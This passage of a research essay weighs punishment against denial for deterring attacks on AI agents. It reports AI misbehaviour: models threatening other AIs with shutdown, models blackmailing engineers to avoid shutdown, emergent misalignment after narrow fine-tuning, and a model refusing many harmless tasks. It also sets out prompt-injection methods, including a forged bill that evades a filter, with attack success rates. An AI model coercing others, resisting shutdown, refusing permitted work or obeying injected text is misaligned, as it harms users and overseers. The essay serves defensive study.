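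Macé and colleagues also think their proposals would matter most for AI systems whose goals humans had failed to control, and humans have less reason to mind if such a system gets a bad deal. But when an ordinary shopping agent gets a bad deal, its owner bears the loss, so the objection has more force in commerce than in the catastrophic conflicts they mainly worry about.

But an agent can get better offers without spite. If it could take a case to the arbitrator for $5 instead of $20, arbitration would be worth $55 to it, and it would turn down any offer below that. This is a better result than spite achieves, and the agent could prove that its fee is low more easily than it could prove that it is spiteful.

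### Carlsmith's argument against threats

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries about even instrumental punishment. His essay *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* is about how humans could keep advanced AI systems from going rogue, so it concerns humans threatening AIs, not AI agents threatening one another. He supports making rogue behaviour unlikely to succeed and rewarding AIs for cooperating, but he is very wary of deterring an AI by making a failed attempt worse for it.

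Carlsmith defines a threat as an action that people would take only, or mainly, because the AI doesn't want them to. This is close to the no-harm test. Retraining a model after it misbehaves is not necessarily a threat in this sense, even if the model would object. He is also more open to withdrawing a benefit people had offered in return for cooperation, although he admits that the line can be hard to draw. He writes that if your plumber tries to steal from you, no longer paying him is different from trying to hurt him.

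Carlsmith's practical argument is about what threats commit an agent to do. Agents usually use power to benefit at least themselves. An agent that has to carry out a threat uses its power for "making things worse by the lights of other agents", even if doing so no longer serves any other purpose. If the agents are powerful enough, the result could be terrible by nearly everyone's standards, including those of the agent that made the threat. Carlsmith considers this basically the worst way the future could go wrong, and finds the game theory of avoiding it worryingly unstable. He concludes that humans should try not to be the first to bring threats into their dealings with AIs.

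Carlsmith's moral argument is that humans would be threatening beings they had created, whose interests may matter morally and who might be unable to opt out. This argument is hard to apply to a buyer's agent that threatens a seller who chose to trade. His practical argument is easier to apply because he states it for powerful agents in general. However, a shopping agent's sham offers are a very minor case, and how much the argument matters depends on how often agents have to carry out their threats. A threat that always worked would destroy nothing and might prevent a good deal of harm, but threats will probably sometimes fail because of false alarms, hijacked agents and accidents.

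LLM agents already make threats without being prompted to. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management* reports experiments in which models managed other AIs. Models from developers other than Anthropic threatened the other AI's existence, for example with shutdown, in 89 of 120 conversations. Anthropic's models did so in 1 of 60. The gap suggests that this behaviour is not inevitable, though it also varied with the set-up.

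Other researchers want agents to keep some willingness to punish. Hammond and colleagues write in a footnote that this willingness is critical to sustaining cooperation in many contexts. They call vengefulness "a crude instrument" and prefer punishments calibrated to avoid unnecessary damage. Macé and colleagues are concerned about spite, but they also want AI agents to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes. They plan to look for policies that leave AIs capable of deterrence without reinforcing vengefulness.

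This is a serious objection to a denial-only rule because it comes from people who share the worry behind that rule. But the agent may not have to do the punishing itself, since a court or marketplace could sometimes do it instead. Where no institution can, the case for letting the agent punish depends on whether developers can train calibrated punishment without getting the crude kind.

### How far a trained trait spreads

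Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on a narrow set of examples, can change a model's behavior far beyond those examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. Its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to its developers' intentions, 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48.

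This effect, called emergent misalignment, also occurs with training data other than code. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

Owain Evans, whose team discovered the effect, offered a partial explanation in an interview with Qureshi (2026). Fine-tuning seems to change the character the model plays. An assistant that is malicious about Python code but kind about everything else would be very strange, and rare in the text the model learned from, so training more easily produces a character that is generally bad. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this explanation with an experiment on a pattern of activity that was linked to the model's persona and existed before fine-tuning. Blocking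 the pattern during fine-tuning prevented the broad misalignment, and adding it to an untouched model produced misalignment.

If Evans is right, the effect of training an agent to punish depends on what sort of character punishes in that way. Firm but fair people, such as referees and judges, are common in human writing, so a model could easily play one who penalises cheats and treats everyone else well. This is a good reason to doubt the third premise. But an agent that makes sham offers is lying to hurt someone, which suits a vindictive character better than a fair one.

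The stated purpose of the training examples also matters. When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. A developer might similarly train an agent on punishments that have a fixed limit and an explanation of what they are meant to prevent.

That precaution could hide the problem instead of solving it. Evans's team added innocent explanations and mixed in good data. The models then looked almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but they often misbehaved again when a prompt resembled the bad training examples. One model learned from recipes that were harmful only if they contained seafood. It gave sensible advice on making money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question mentioned the maritime industry. An agent trained to punish false listings might pass every standard test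 but turn vindictive when a seller makes a mistake.

Other research suggests that trained traits often fail to generalize. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's efforts to shape the character of its model Claude have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model trained on misaligned documents. The model did worse on tests that resembled the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning and did not extend to more realistic tests. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* discusses the models that blackmailed engineers in a test to avoid shutdown. Training on similar scenarios stopped the blackmail in that test but did not reduce misalignment in separate audits.

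These findings conflict less than they seem to. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that emergent misalignment is broad but patchy, and even the model trained on flawed code answered most questions normally. If 6% of answers across many subjects are bad, that is enough to show that a bad trait has spread alarmingly far, or that a good trait has not spread far enough. Evans expects the effects of narrow training in good behaviour to spread as well, but he says that developers need much greater reliability from it, because bad behaviour in one conversation in a thousand would still affect a lot of people.

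An agent trained to punish might carry its willingness to punish over to new situations without the limits it was taught. Teaching an agent to punish only proven cheats, and no more than it needs to, is the kind of character training that Lindsey found to be narrow. None of these experiments trained a model to punish, so this outcome is only a possibility.

The evidence also poses a problem for denial, since training an agent not to retaliate may generalize just as narrowly. An agent that walks away from dishonest phone sellers might still take revenge on someone who sabotages its code, because its training text includes so much about how people respond to sabotage.

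### An experiment on bounded punishment

Researchers could test directly whether bounded, instrumental punishment stays bounded. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* already puts more emphasis on how spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness emerge in language models and how to steer them. An experiment could take several copies of one model and fine-tune them on the same trades with dishonest sellers, changing only the response:

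- One copy imposes a small, fixed loss on proven cheats who will trade again, and explains that the aim is to prevent more cheating.
- Another imposes the same losses without giving a reason.
- A third uses only denial, so it checks the goods, refuses bad deals and leaves.

An unmodified copy would serve as a comparison. Spite needs its own tests, because a general misalignment score would reveal little and traits that seem to belong together can change independently. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that two fine-tuned models can have the same score and misbehave in different ways, and it measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) strengthened features inside Llama-3.3-70B that correspond to Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The model became more exploitative, aggressive and callous, but kept its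 ability to work out what others think and feel.

The most useful test is a game in which punishment can't deter anybody. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) contains a suitable one. Two players start with 100 points, and each can give the other 50, which the game doubles. The model is told that it gave and its partner didn't. It can then give up 6 points to remove 30 of its partner's. If the model is also told that the two will never meet again and that nobody else will find out, it should keep its 6 points if it punishes only to deter. A copy that punishes more often than the denial-only copy has probably become vengeful.

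A test for general spite needs a partner who has done nothing wrong. In one example from *neuralFOMO* (2025), Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to lower its opponent's score. The paper treats this as envy, but the opponent had just made an aggressive move, so it could equally have been revenge. Researchers could also wait until an agent is halfway through punishing a seller, tell it that the seller had made an honest mistake, and see whether it stops.

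Games alone would be weak evidence. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that small changes in wording can strongly affect how LLM agents play, and that the models' training data probably included the classic games. The tests should also include everyday work such as hiring or reviewing code. Some should mention phones and false listings, in case the trait appears only when the topic is close to its original subject. To be 95% confident that an agent punishes innocent people less than once in a thousand cases, the researchers would need about 3,000 varied trials with no failures.

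They could also vary the training environment. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) suggests comparing models trained only on zero-sum games with models that also trained on cooperative or mixed games, to see which become spiteful. A similar comparison for the grim-trigger example would train some agents together until cheating died out, while others kept encountering an occasional staged cheat. If Macé and colleagues are right about untriggered punishments, the first group should respond more harshly when cheating reappears.

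## Making attacks on AI agents fail, and how attackers adapt

The fourth premise of the case for denial is that defenders can make most attacks on an agent fail or yield little. For agents that handle money, data or contracts, much of the research concerns prompt injection, the technique that the Mantis decoys use against intruders. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or an invoice.

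Models fall for this because instructions and data reach them as one stream of text. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, compare it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ran as a command to a database. Programmers stopped that attack by fixing the structure of each command before adding the user's text, which worked better than trying to recognise malicious text. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates commands from data, so they argue that the separation has to happen outside the model. (They work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on this principle.)

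### Layers of protection

Each layer below works without punishment and changes at least one of three terms in the attacker's condition, which are d (the chance that the defence holds), W (the attacker's gain from success) and L (the attacker's loss from failure).

| Layer | What it does | Effect on the attacker's condition |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent can reach only the accounts, files and people that its task requires | Shrinks W |
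| Separation of instructions from untrusted text | The model that plans the agent's actions never reads outsiders' messages | Raises d |
| Checks outside the model | Ordinary code approves or blocks each action | Raises d |
| Spending limits | Code caps each payment and the daily total | Shrinks W |
| Escrow | A third party holds the money until the goods arrive | Raises d, and raises L if the cheat has already paid for shipping |
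| Backups and spare copies | The owner can restore lost data or replace a disabled agent | Shrinks W for a saboteur, but not for a thief |
| Readiness to walk away | The agent drops a deal that is worse than its alternatives | Shrinks W, and raises L by wasting the other side's time |

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to limit an agent's permissions and check its requests from outside. By default, the agent can't send anything to anyone. For each task, it receives a narrow permission that names the recipient, the kind of data and the purpose. Its owner's organisation can withdraw that permission. A separate program running alongside the agent intercepts every request and allows it, removes sensitive details, blocks it or asks the user. An agent that outsiders can manipulate can't reliably police itself, so the rules come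 from a part of the system that the agent can't reach.

Tran and colleagues acknowledge that fixed rules can stop the agent from contacting an unapproved company, but not from telling an approved one too much. They would use a model to judge those cases, which brings back some of the uncertainty. Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among the field's tasks.

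The best-known design for separating instructions from data is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. One model sees only the owner's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted material but can't use any tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and can check that origin against security rules before every action. A hidden instruction may change what the second model reports, or which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new step.

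Limits and delays matter most for actions that nobody can undo. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, point out that a monitor can't stop an irreversible action that takes effect instantly, because the action is over by the time the monitor detects it. Trading firms therefore cap the size of an order before it reaches the exchange. A compulsory delay between ordering a payment and completing it also helps, by giving the monitor time to act.

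### A forged bill

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated fraud that got past one of these defences, a filter called PIGuard. The owner asked a banking agent to pay a bill saved in a file, which the attacker had altered to divert money to another account. A crude version of the forgery contained explicit instructions for the agent. PIGuard deleted most of them, and the fraud failed. The improved version contained no instructions and looked like an ordinary bill with new account details. PIGuard let it through, and the agent paid the attacker.

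Suppose the bill is for $400 and the agent has the other layers as well. CaMeL's separation fixes the plan in advance, which is to read the bill and then pay the amount shown to the account shown. The forged bill can't make the agent email out the owner's bank statements. But it can still supply the wrong account number, because the owner's request didn't specify one and the agent takes it from the bill.

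A check outside the model then compares the account number with the one on last month's bill. The number has changed, and the new one comes from a file that an outsider could have edited, so the check stops the payment and asks the owner. If the owner approves it by mistake, a $500 spending limit doesn't stop it, though it would have stopped a forged bill for $4,000. The bank holds first payments to new accounts for a day, which gives the agent time to ask the company whether its details have changed. If the company says no, the agent cancels the payment and pays the right account, using a backup of the original bill. If nobody answers, the agent can refuse to pay until someone does.

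Suppose 28% of forgeries get past the filter and fool the model, the owner wrongly approves one in ten of those, and the bank's delay catches half of the approved payments. The fraud then succeeds 1.4% of the time, and an attempt is worth $5.60 to the attacker. This assumes the layers fail independently, which is optimistic, because a forgery good enough to get past the filter is more likely to fool the owner too. If the owner approves half the forgeries that get that far, the fraud succeeds 7% of the time.

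### How well the defences hold

The 28% is PIGuard's actual failure rate in one of Ma and colleagues' tests. They tried ten defences on simulated banking, travel and workplace tasks, first against a fixed set of attacks and then against an attacker that adapted. The adaptive attacker used a language model to rewrite each attack over six rounds, and learned only how often each version succeeded. These are the results for four of the defences on agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model:

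| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters what the agent reads | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filters what the agent reads | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filters what the agent reads | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits what the agent does | 2.6% | 6.4% |

With no defence, the adaptive attacker succeeded 52.4% of the time. Progent, which checks each action against a list of permissions, reduced this to 7.7%, and CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. Unlike a filter, a limit on actions can work even if the attack goes undetected. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a much stronger model, the adaptive attacker still beat PIGuard 8.2% of the time.

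With most of the filters, the adaptive attack also succeeded less often when the owner's request was more specific. With PIGuard in place, it succeeded 17% of the time when the request spelled out the action and all its details, and 54% of the time when the owner told the agent to do whatever some document said, though the second figure comes from only 24 cases. An owner can therefore make an agent more resistant to attack by giving it more precise instructions.

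Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average across five models. When each agent used CaMeL separately, 0.2% succeeded. In every remaining success, an agent passed on text it had read from an outside source, and the next agent treated it as an instruction from the agent that had delegated the work. An extended version of CaMeL that sends such text through a separate channel stopped all the attacks.

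Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for much of these averages. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any help, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still have beaten it. *AutoDojo* supports this warning, as does *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which adaptive attackers fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) reported that models' resistance still drops as the attacking model gets stronger.

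Defences that limit actions have faced fewer tests of this kind. Narisetty and colleagues attacked an agent that ran on a small open model and was protected by Progent. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to deceive it succeeded 2.6% of the time. They acknowledge that this low rate may be due more to a weak attack than to a strong defence, because disguising the request as harmless also seems to have made it less persuasive to the agent.

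Developers publish their own figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to VentureBeat, the card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Digital Applied (2026), citing the card for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against that model, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5, a closely related model, achieved the best result so far on an outside company's prompt-injection benchmark. Models are getting harder to fool, but a figure for coding is weak evidence of how well an agent that shops through a web browser would resist attacks.

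### How hardening can work twice

Protection stops some attacks directly and can also lead attackers to put in less effort. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of AI agents in finance, the two effects are equally large.

Suppose a fraudster can gain $400 from an agent and each hour of work has a 2% chance of succeeding, so an hour is worth $8. The first hour costs the fraudster $1, the second $2, and so on, because the easy ideas run out. The fraudster works for 8 hours and can expect 0.16 successful frauds. If the owner hardens the agent so that the chance of success falls to 1% an hour, an hour is worth only $4 and the fraudster stops after 4 hours. Halving the chance of success therefore cuts the expected number of frauds to 0.04, and the expected harm to a quarter of what it was.

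Let s be the chance of success per unit of effort, V the prize, and κ the rate at which each added unit of effort gets more expensive. The attacker gains most by putting in Vs/κ units of effort. Expected successes are effort times s, or Vs²/κ, so halving s cuts them to a quarter. With Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative values, protection that removes half of the attacker's opportunity cuts the chance of a catastrophe from about 15% to 4%. They describe this as a formal version of deterrence by denial.

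The result depends on several assumptions:

- Success is rare, so twice the effort brings about twice the successes.
- Each extra hour costs more than the last. If every hour cost $1 and the fraudster had only 8 hours, they would work all 8 either way, and hardening would only halve the harm. If every hour cost $5, the same hardening would stop the fraudster altogether.
- The attacker knows about the protection. A fraudster who still expected 2% would work the full 8 hours, and the harm would again only halve.
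- The attacker doesn't spend the four hours it saves on attacking someone else.

Nagaraj and Lee say their numbers are illustrative and that the attacker's capabilities are the hardest part to estimate, so the factor of four is best taken as an example of how large the effect could be. The assumption about rising costs looks particularly doubtful for attacks that a program can repeat thousands of times.

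### When failed attempts cost nothing

Against a defence that stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.63. Whether those attempts are worth making depends on L, the cost of a failed attempt. With a prize of $400 and a 1% chance of success, each attempt brings in $4 on average. If a failure costs a cent, the attacker can expect to spend about a dollar to gain $400. If a failure costs more than about $4.04, the attacker would lose money on average and has no reason to start.

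In practice, attempts aren't independent. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, which succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. Some situations apparently resist far more attempts than others, but repeated attempts still help attackers. When Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, the success rate rose from 17.8% at the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% by the 200th with extra safeguards.

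An owner or marketplace can raise L by charging for new accounts or requiring a deposit, and it can also limit the number of attempts. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has only about a 3% chance of succeeding within three attempts, so locking an account after three failures helps a lot, provided the attacker can't easily open another. Asking the owner to confirm every unusual request doesn't limit attempts, so a persistent attacker can keep asking until the owner approves one by mistake.

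Attackers also have to spend some resources. *PIPETTE* (2026) notes that attacks which improve through repeated contact with the target can need hundreds of trial runs per task, plus extra calls to other models. But the adaptive attacker in *AutoDojo* needed only six rounds. If an agent's model and defences are publicly available, attackers can also rehearse on their own copy, where their attempts don't count towards a lock-out.

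### Copies with the same weakness

Suppose a new kind of forged bill has a 1% chance of fooling an agent, and 1,000 owners use such agents. If the agents fail independently, about ten owners lose money. If the agents all run on the same model with the same defences, the forgery may fool all of them or none. The average loss is the same, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 owners lose money at once. A spare copy of the agent doesn't help, because the same forgery would fool it too.

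A widely used model is also a more attractive target. A trick that costs $10,000 to develop and yields $50 from each agent loses money against fewer than 200 agents but is profitable against a million. In an illustration by Nagaraj and Lee, a profit-seeking attacker prefers to attack the shared model once at least 36 agents depend on it, while for an attacker who mostly wants to do damage, the threshold is 5. Protecting the shared model better raises these thresholds, but a model with millions of users would need a great deal of protection to deter attackers.

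Defences can also share weaknesses. Five filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss one in 100,000 if their mistakes were independent, but could miss almost 10% if they were all built on the same model. An agent's owner gains more from two different kinds of check, such as a model that reads a bill and ordinary code that compares account numbers, than from several copies of one.

Dividing agents into isolated groups limits how far an attack can spread. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, an attack that passes from agent to agent reaches 80% of them when all are connected, but only 20% when they form four separate groups and the attack starts in one of them. An attacker that can enter all four groups reaches 80% again, so the groups also need separate passwords and suppliers.

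### Where attackers go instead

Hardening can move attacks elsewhere instead of preventing them, which criminologists call displacement. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union responded to missile defences by putting several warheads on one missile and adding decoys. The attacker in the forged bill example did the same on a small scale, switching to text that looked like ordinary data once the filter blocked explicit instructions.

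Nagaraj and Lee model this switch for an attacker who divides a fixed amount of effort between attacks that monitors can detect and attacks they can't. In their illustration, the attacker puts 14% of the effort into undetectable attacks when the defender spends nothing on detection, and nearly all of it when the defender spends heavily. The harm from those attacks rises from 0.15 to 0.40. They conclude that detection makes the worst risks worse, and that past a certain level of attacker capability the defender should spend the whole budget on prevention.

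That conclusion depends on the undetectable attacks being much more serious than the detectable ones. In the same illustration, detection cuts the total harm from both kinds from about 1.08 to 0.40. The warning is probably right for a bank whose agents could make irreversible transfers, but a shopping agent that loses $20 now and then would still be better off with the monitor.

Attackers can also move to weaker targets. A thief who sees a lock on one car may move to the next, and forgers may avoid an agent known to check every account number and target ones that don't. The owner of the hardened agent benefits even if attackers move on, but other owners may lose.

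Hidden car trackers, by contrast, make every car riskier to steal, because thieves can't tell which cars have one. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998), the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied Lojack, a concealed radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. They found that car theft fell sharply where Lojack was available, and that buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit. Some of this deterrence probably came from the threat of punishment, since a tracker can also lead the police to the thief.

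A marketplace could copy the idea by inspecting a random share of shipments without telling sellers which ones. But the marketplace would probably have to pay for the inspections, because most of the benefit would go to buyers other than the one whose parcel it opened.

Nagaraj and Lee find a similar shortfall when attacks can spread between companies. Each company protects itself against the harm it would suffer but ignores the harm it would pass on to others. In their simulated network, requiring every company to invest what is best for the whole group cut expected harm by 39%.

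### The cost of defence

Defences also make agents worse at legitimate tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to figures that Narisetty and colleagues quote. On a set of industrial tasks involving several agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that its completion rate was 21.6 percentage points lower on average, and 13.4 points lower with the two strongest models. The program has to be written before the agent has seen any of the data, which causes difficulty when the next step depends on what the data contains. Stronger models seem to handle this better.

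Other defences can interfere more with an agent's work. In Narisetty and colleagues' test, Progent cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 45% to 27% and needed about 15 times as many calls to the model. On a second set of tasks in *AutoDojo*, meant to be closer to everyday use, agents with Progent completed fewer than 7%, compared with 37% or 47% for undefended agents. Models can also be overcautious without any added defence. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in one of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, possibly because it recognised material from a benchmark about attacks.

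Whether such losses are acceptable depends on how common fraud is. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 purchases. Ten are frauds that would each cost its owner $400, and the other 990 are honest purchases worth $20 each to the owner. Without a defence, the agent falls for half the frauds and the owner loses $2,000. A defence that stops every fraud but also loses 7% of honest purchases costs the owner $1,386, so it is worth having. If it loses 18% of them, it costs $3,564 and would be worth having only if at least 18 in every 1,000 purchases were frauds.

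When a defence blocks a purchase, the agent can ask its owner to decide instead of abandoning it. This recovers much of the lost business but takes up the owner's time, and Narisetty and colleagues warn that people who receive many such requests get tired of them. An owner who has approved forty legitimate payments in a day may well approve a forged one too.

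## Extortion: harm that defence cannot block

The layers that stop a forged bill do little against someone who threatens harm outside the agent's own systems. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario in which ScamCo, a fraudulent company, offers a restaurant owner a listing in its online directory for a large fee. When the owner declines, ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant unless the owner pays.

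This is extortion, which means demanding a concession by threatening a harm that the threatener would otherwise have no reason to inflict. ScamCo gains nothing from the rumours themselves, and spreading them costs it money.

Suppose an AI agent handles the restaurant's business. It can protect the bank account and the booking system, but it can't control what strangers tell the restaurant's customers. ScamCo can threaten anything the owner cares about, including the owner's reputation, staff and family, and it needs only one exposed target. If the agent has goals of its own, such as continuing to run, ScamCo could threaten those too. This makes extortion the hardest case for denial. The agent often can't block the harm, but it can still deny ScamCo its gain by refusing to pay.

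### From locked files to stolen ones

In ransomware attacks, defenders protected one thing and extortionists started threatening another. Extortionists originally encrypted a company's files and sold it the key, but companies with good backups could restore their files without the key. According to ThaiCERT's *Ransomware Trends in 2026 Shift Toward Data Extortion Without File Encryption* (2026), the share of victims who paid fell from 76% in 2019 to 28% in 2026.

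As backups improved, attackers increasingly stole data and threatened to publish it, which backups cannot prevent. VPNCentral's *Google warns ransomware actors are shifting tactics as profits fall* reports Google's estimate that extortion by data theft alone grew from about 2% of financially motivated incidents in 2020 to more than 15% in 2025. Many attackers both encrypt and steal data. Google found data theft in 77% of the ransomware intrusions it observed in 2025.

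Victims are also paying less often when attackers only steal data. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, found that 19% paid in such cases in the third quarter of 2025, as TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?* reported. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) puts the figure at 15% for the second quarter of 2026, when the payment rate for all kinds of attack also reached a record low.

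These figures cover only Coveware's clients, who have expert advice. In a survey for Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026*, 48% of victims with encrypted data paid the ransom, close to the average for the past four years. Black Kite's *Ransomware Payments* warns against comparing rates from such different groups. So refusing to pay has become more common among Coveware's clients, but perhaps not among victims in general.

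One reason to refuse is that paying gives a company little assurance that stolen data will stay secret. A company can test a decryption key, but it can't check that a thief has deleted every copy of a file. When police took down the LockBit group in February 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. In June 2026 another group stole customer records from the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid to have the records deleted, but a separate criminal group had samples of them, and the extortion continued. Schelling explained that a threat needs an assurance that compliance will prevent the harm, which data thieves struggle to give.

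Attackers have also adapted to victims' refusal to pay. In Coveware's data, the median payment halved to $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, but the average rose 176% to about $1.9 million because a few victims paid very large sums. Many of the large payments came from law firms with sensitive client files. The group responsible, Silent Ransom, sometimes sent people posing as IT staff into the firms' offices. SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Groups May Pivot Back to Encryption as Data Theft Tactics Falter* reports that attackers may also return to locking files, since theft alone no longer pays well.

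### When refusal deters

The attacker's condition also applies to a threat. Here d is the chance that the victim refuses, W is what the threatener gains if the victim yields, and L is the cost of carrying out the threat. Suppose yielding would give ScamCo 10 and spreading the rumours would cost it 1. If p is the chance that the restaurant yields, the threat is worth

10p − (1 − p)

to ScamCo. This is positive whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. At a 15% chance of yielding the threat is worth 0.65, and at 5% it loses 0.45. Refusal can therefore deter ScamCo, but an agent that refuses most of the time isn't refusing often enough.

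Data thieves must also pay to break in. If each break-in costs $10,000 and a victim who yields pays $150,000, theft is profitable when more than about 7% of victims pay. The 15% payment rate that Coveware reports is a record low, but it is still about twice that threshold.

The result changes a good deal with the kind of threatener.

| Threatener | Effect on the threatener of carrying out the threat | When threatening pays |
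|---|---|---|
| Pays to do harm | Loses 1 | If the chance of yielding is above 1 in 11 |
| Does harm for free | None | If there is any chance of yielding |
| Wants the harm anyway | Gains 2 | Always |

If an extortionist loses nothing by carrying out a threat, refusing to pay is a deterrent only if refusal is certain. A program that sends threats to 10,000 restaurants for almost nothing makes money if a single one pays. Carrying out a threat can even benefit the extortionist, because publishing one victim's files frightens the next. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, notes a similar fear that kidnappers with many captives may kill some to make the families or employers of the rest pay quickly.

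Some threateners, however, want to do the harm anyway. A rival restaurant that would gain 2 from the rumours has a reason to spread them whether or not it asks for money. Strictly speaking, this isn't extortion, because the rival is offering to give up something it would like to do. If the victim refuses to pay the 10, the rival can still gain 2 by spreading the rumours.

Threateners can also commit themselves in advance. After a refusal, ScamCo would save 1 by not spreading the rumours, so its threat has the same credibility problem as a threat to punish. It could solve this by setting up a program that nobody can cancel and that spreads the rumours on Friday unless the fee has arrived. If the rumours would cost the restaurant 50, an agent that decides case by case will pay the fee of 10.

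An agent known to refuse every time would give ScamCo no reason to set up the program. This works only if ScamCo learns of the policy beforehand and believes it. If ScamCo commits itself without checking the agent's policy, the agent's refusal costs the restaurant 50 instead of 10. Giving in to ten threats costs as much as refusing two, so always refusing is worthwhile only if it prevents more than four threats in five.

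A restaurant's risk of being threatened also depends on whether others would pay. Suppose ScamCo can threaten 1,000 restaurants and can't tell which will pay. If 100 would pay, it gains 1,000 from them and spends 900 on rumours about the rest, so it threatens them all. If only 90 would pay, it would lose 10 overall, so it leaves everyone alone. The ten extra restaurants that would pay therefore expose 900 others to rumours. Debabrata Dey likewise says in the University of Kansas' *Corporate victims of ransomware may make matters worse by paying attackers* that each ransomware payment encourages hackers to come back for everyone else.

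A developer with many customers could influence this more than any one restaurant, by making every copy of its agent refuse to pay and announcing that publicly. ScamCo could then skip those restaurants and threaten the others. For this to work, the owners would also have to be unable, or at least unwilling, to overrule their agents and pay.

### Refusing to pay kidnappers

The United States and Britain have long refused to make concessions to terrorists who take hostages. Jenkins, who began studying the question at RAND in the 1970s, found little evidence that the policy protects Americans. He says it may fail because kidnappers do not know about it, do not believe it, or do not care.

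Kidnappers have had reason to doubt the US policy of refusing concessions. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages released from Lebanon. Families and employers also pay ransoms, and a criminal gang doesn't care whose money it gets. Despite the policy, 10.7% of cases involving American hostages between 2001 and 2013 included concessions. Similarly, if the restaurant's agent always refuses but its insurer quietly pays, ScamCo will count that as yielding.

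Other kidnappers want publicity, a shield against bombing, or an excuse to kill a hostage and blame a government. They get some of what they want even if nobody pays, like the rival restaurant that gains from the rumours.

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) examined 1,185 Westerners taken hostage since 2001 and found no clear link between a country's policy and how many of its citizens were kidnapped. The United States had the most, 225, while Italy had 148, France 143 and Britain 137. Policy did seem to affect whether hostages were released. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from EU countries other than Britain, but 33% of the British and 25% of the Americans. Jenkins points out that some of that gap may reflect the groups' particular hatred of the United States.

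Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) reached a more favourable conclusion about refusal in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They tracked how the rate of kidnapping changed over time for three groups of countries. By Jenkins's account, they found that concessions to kidnappers encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013.

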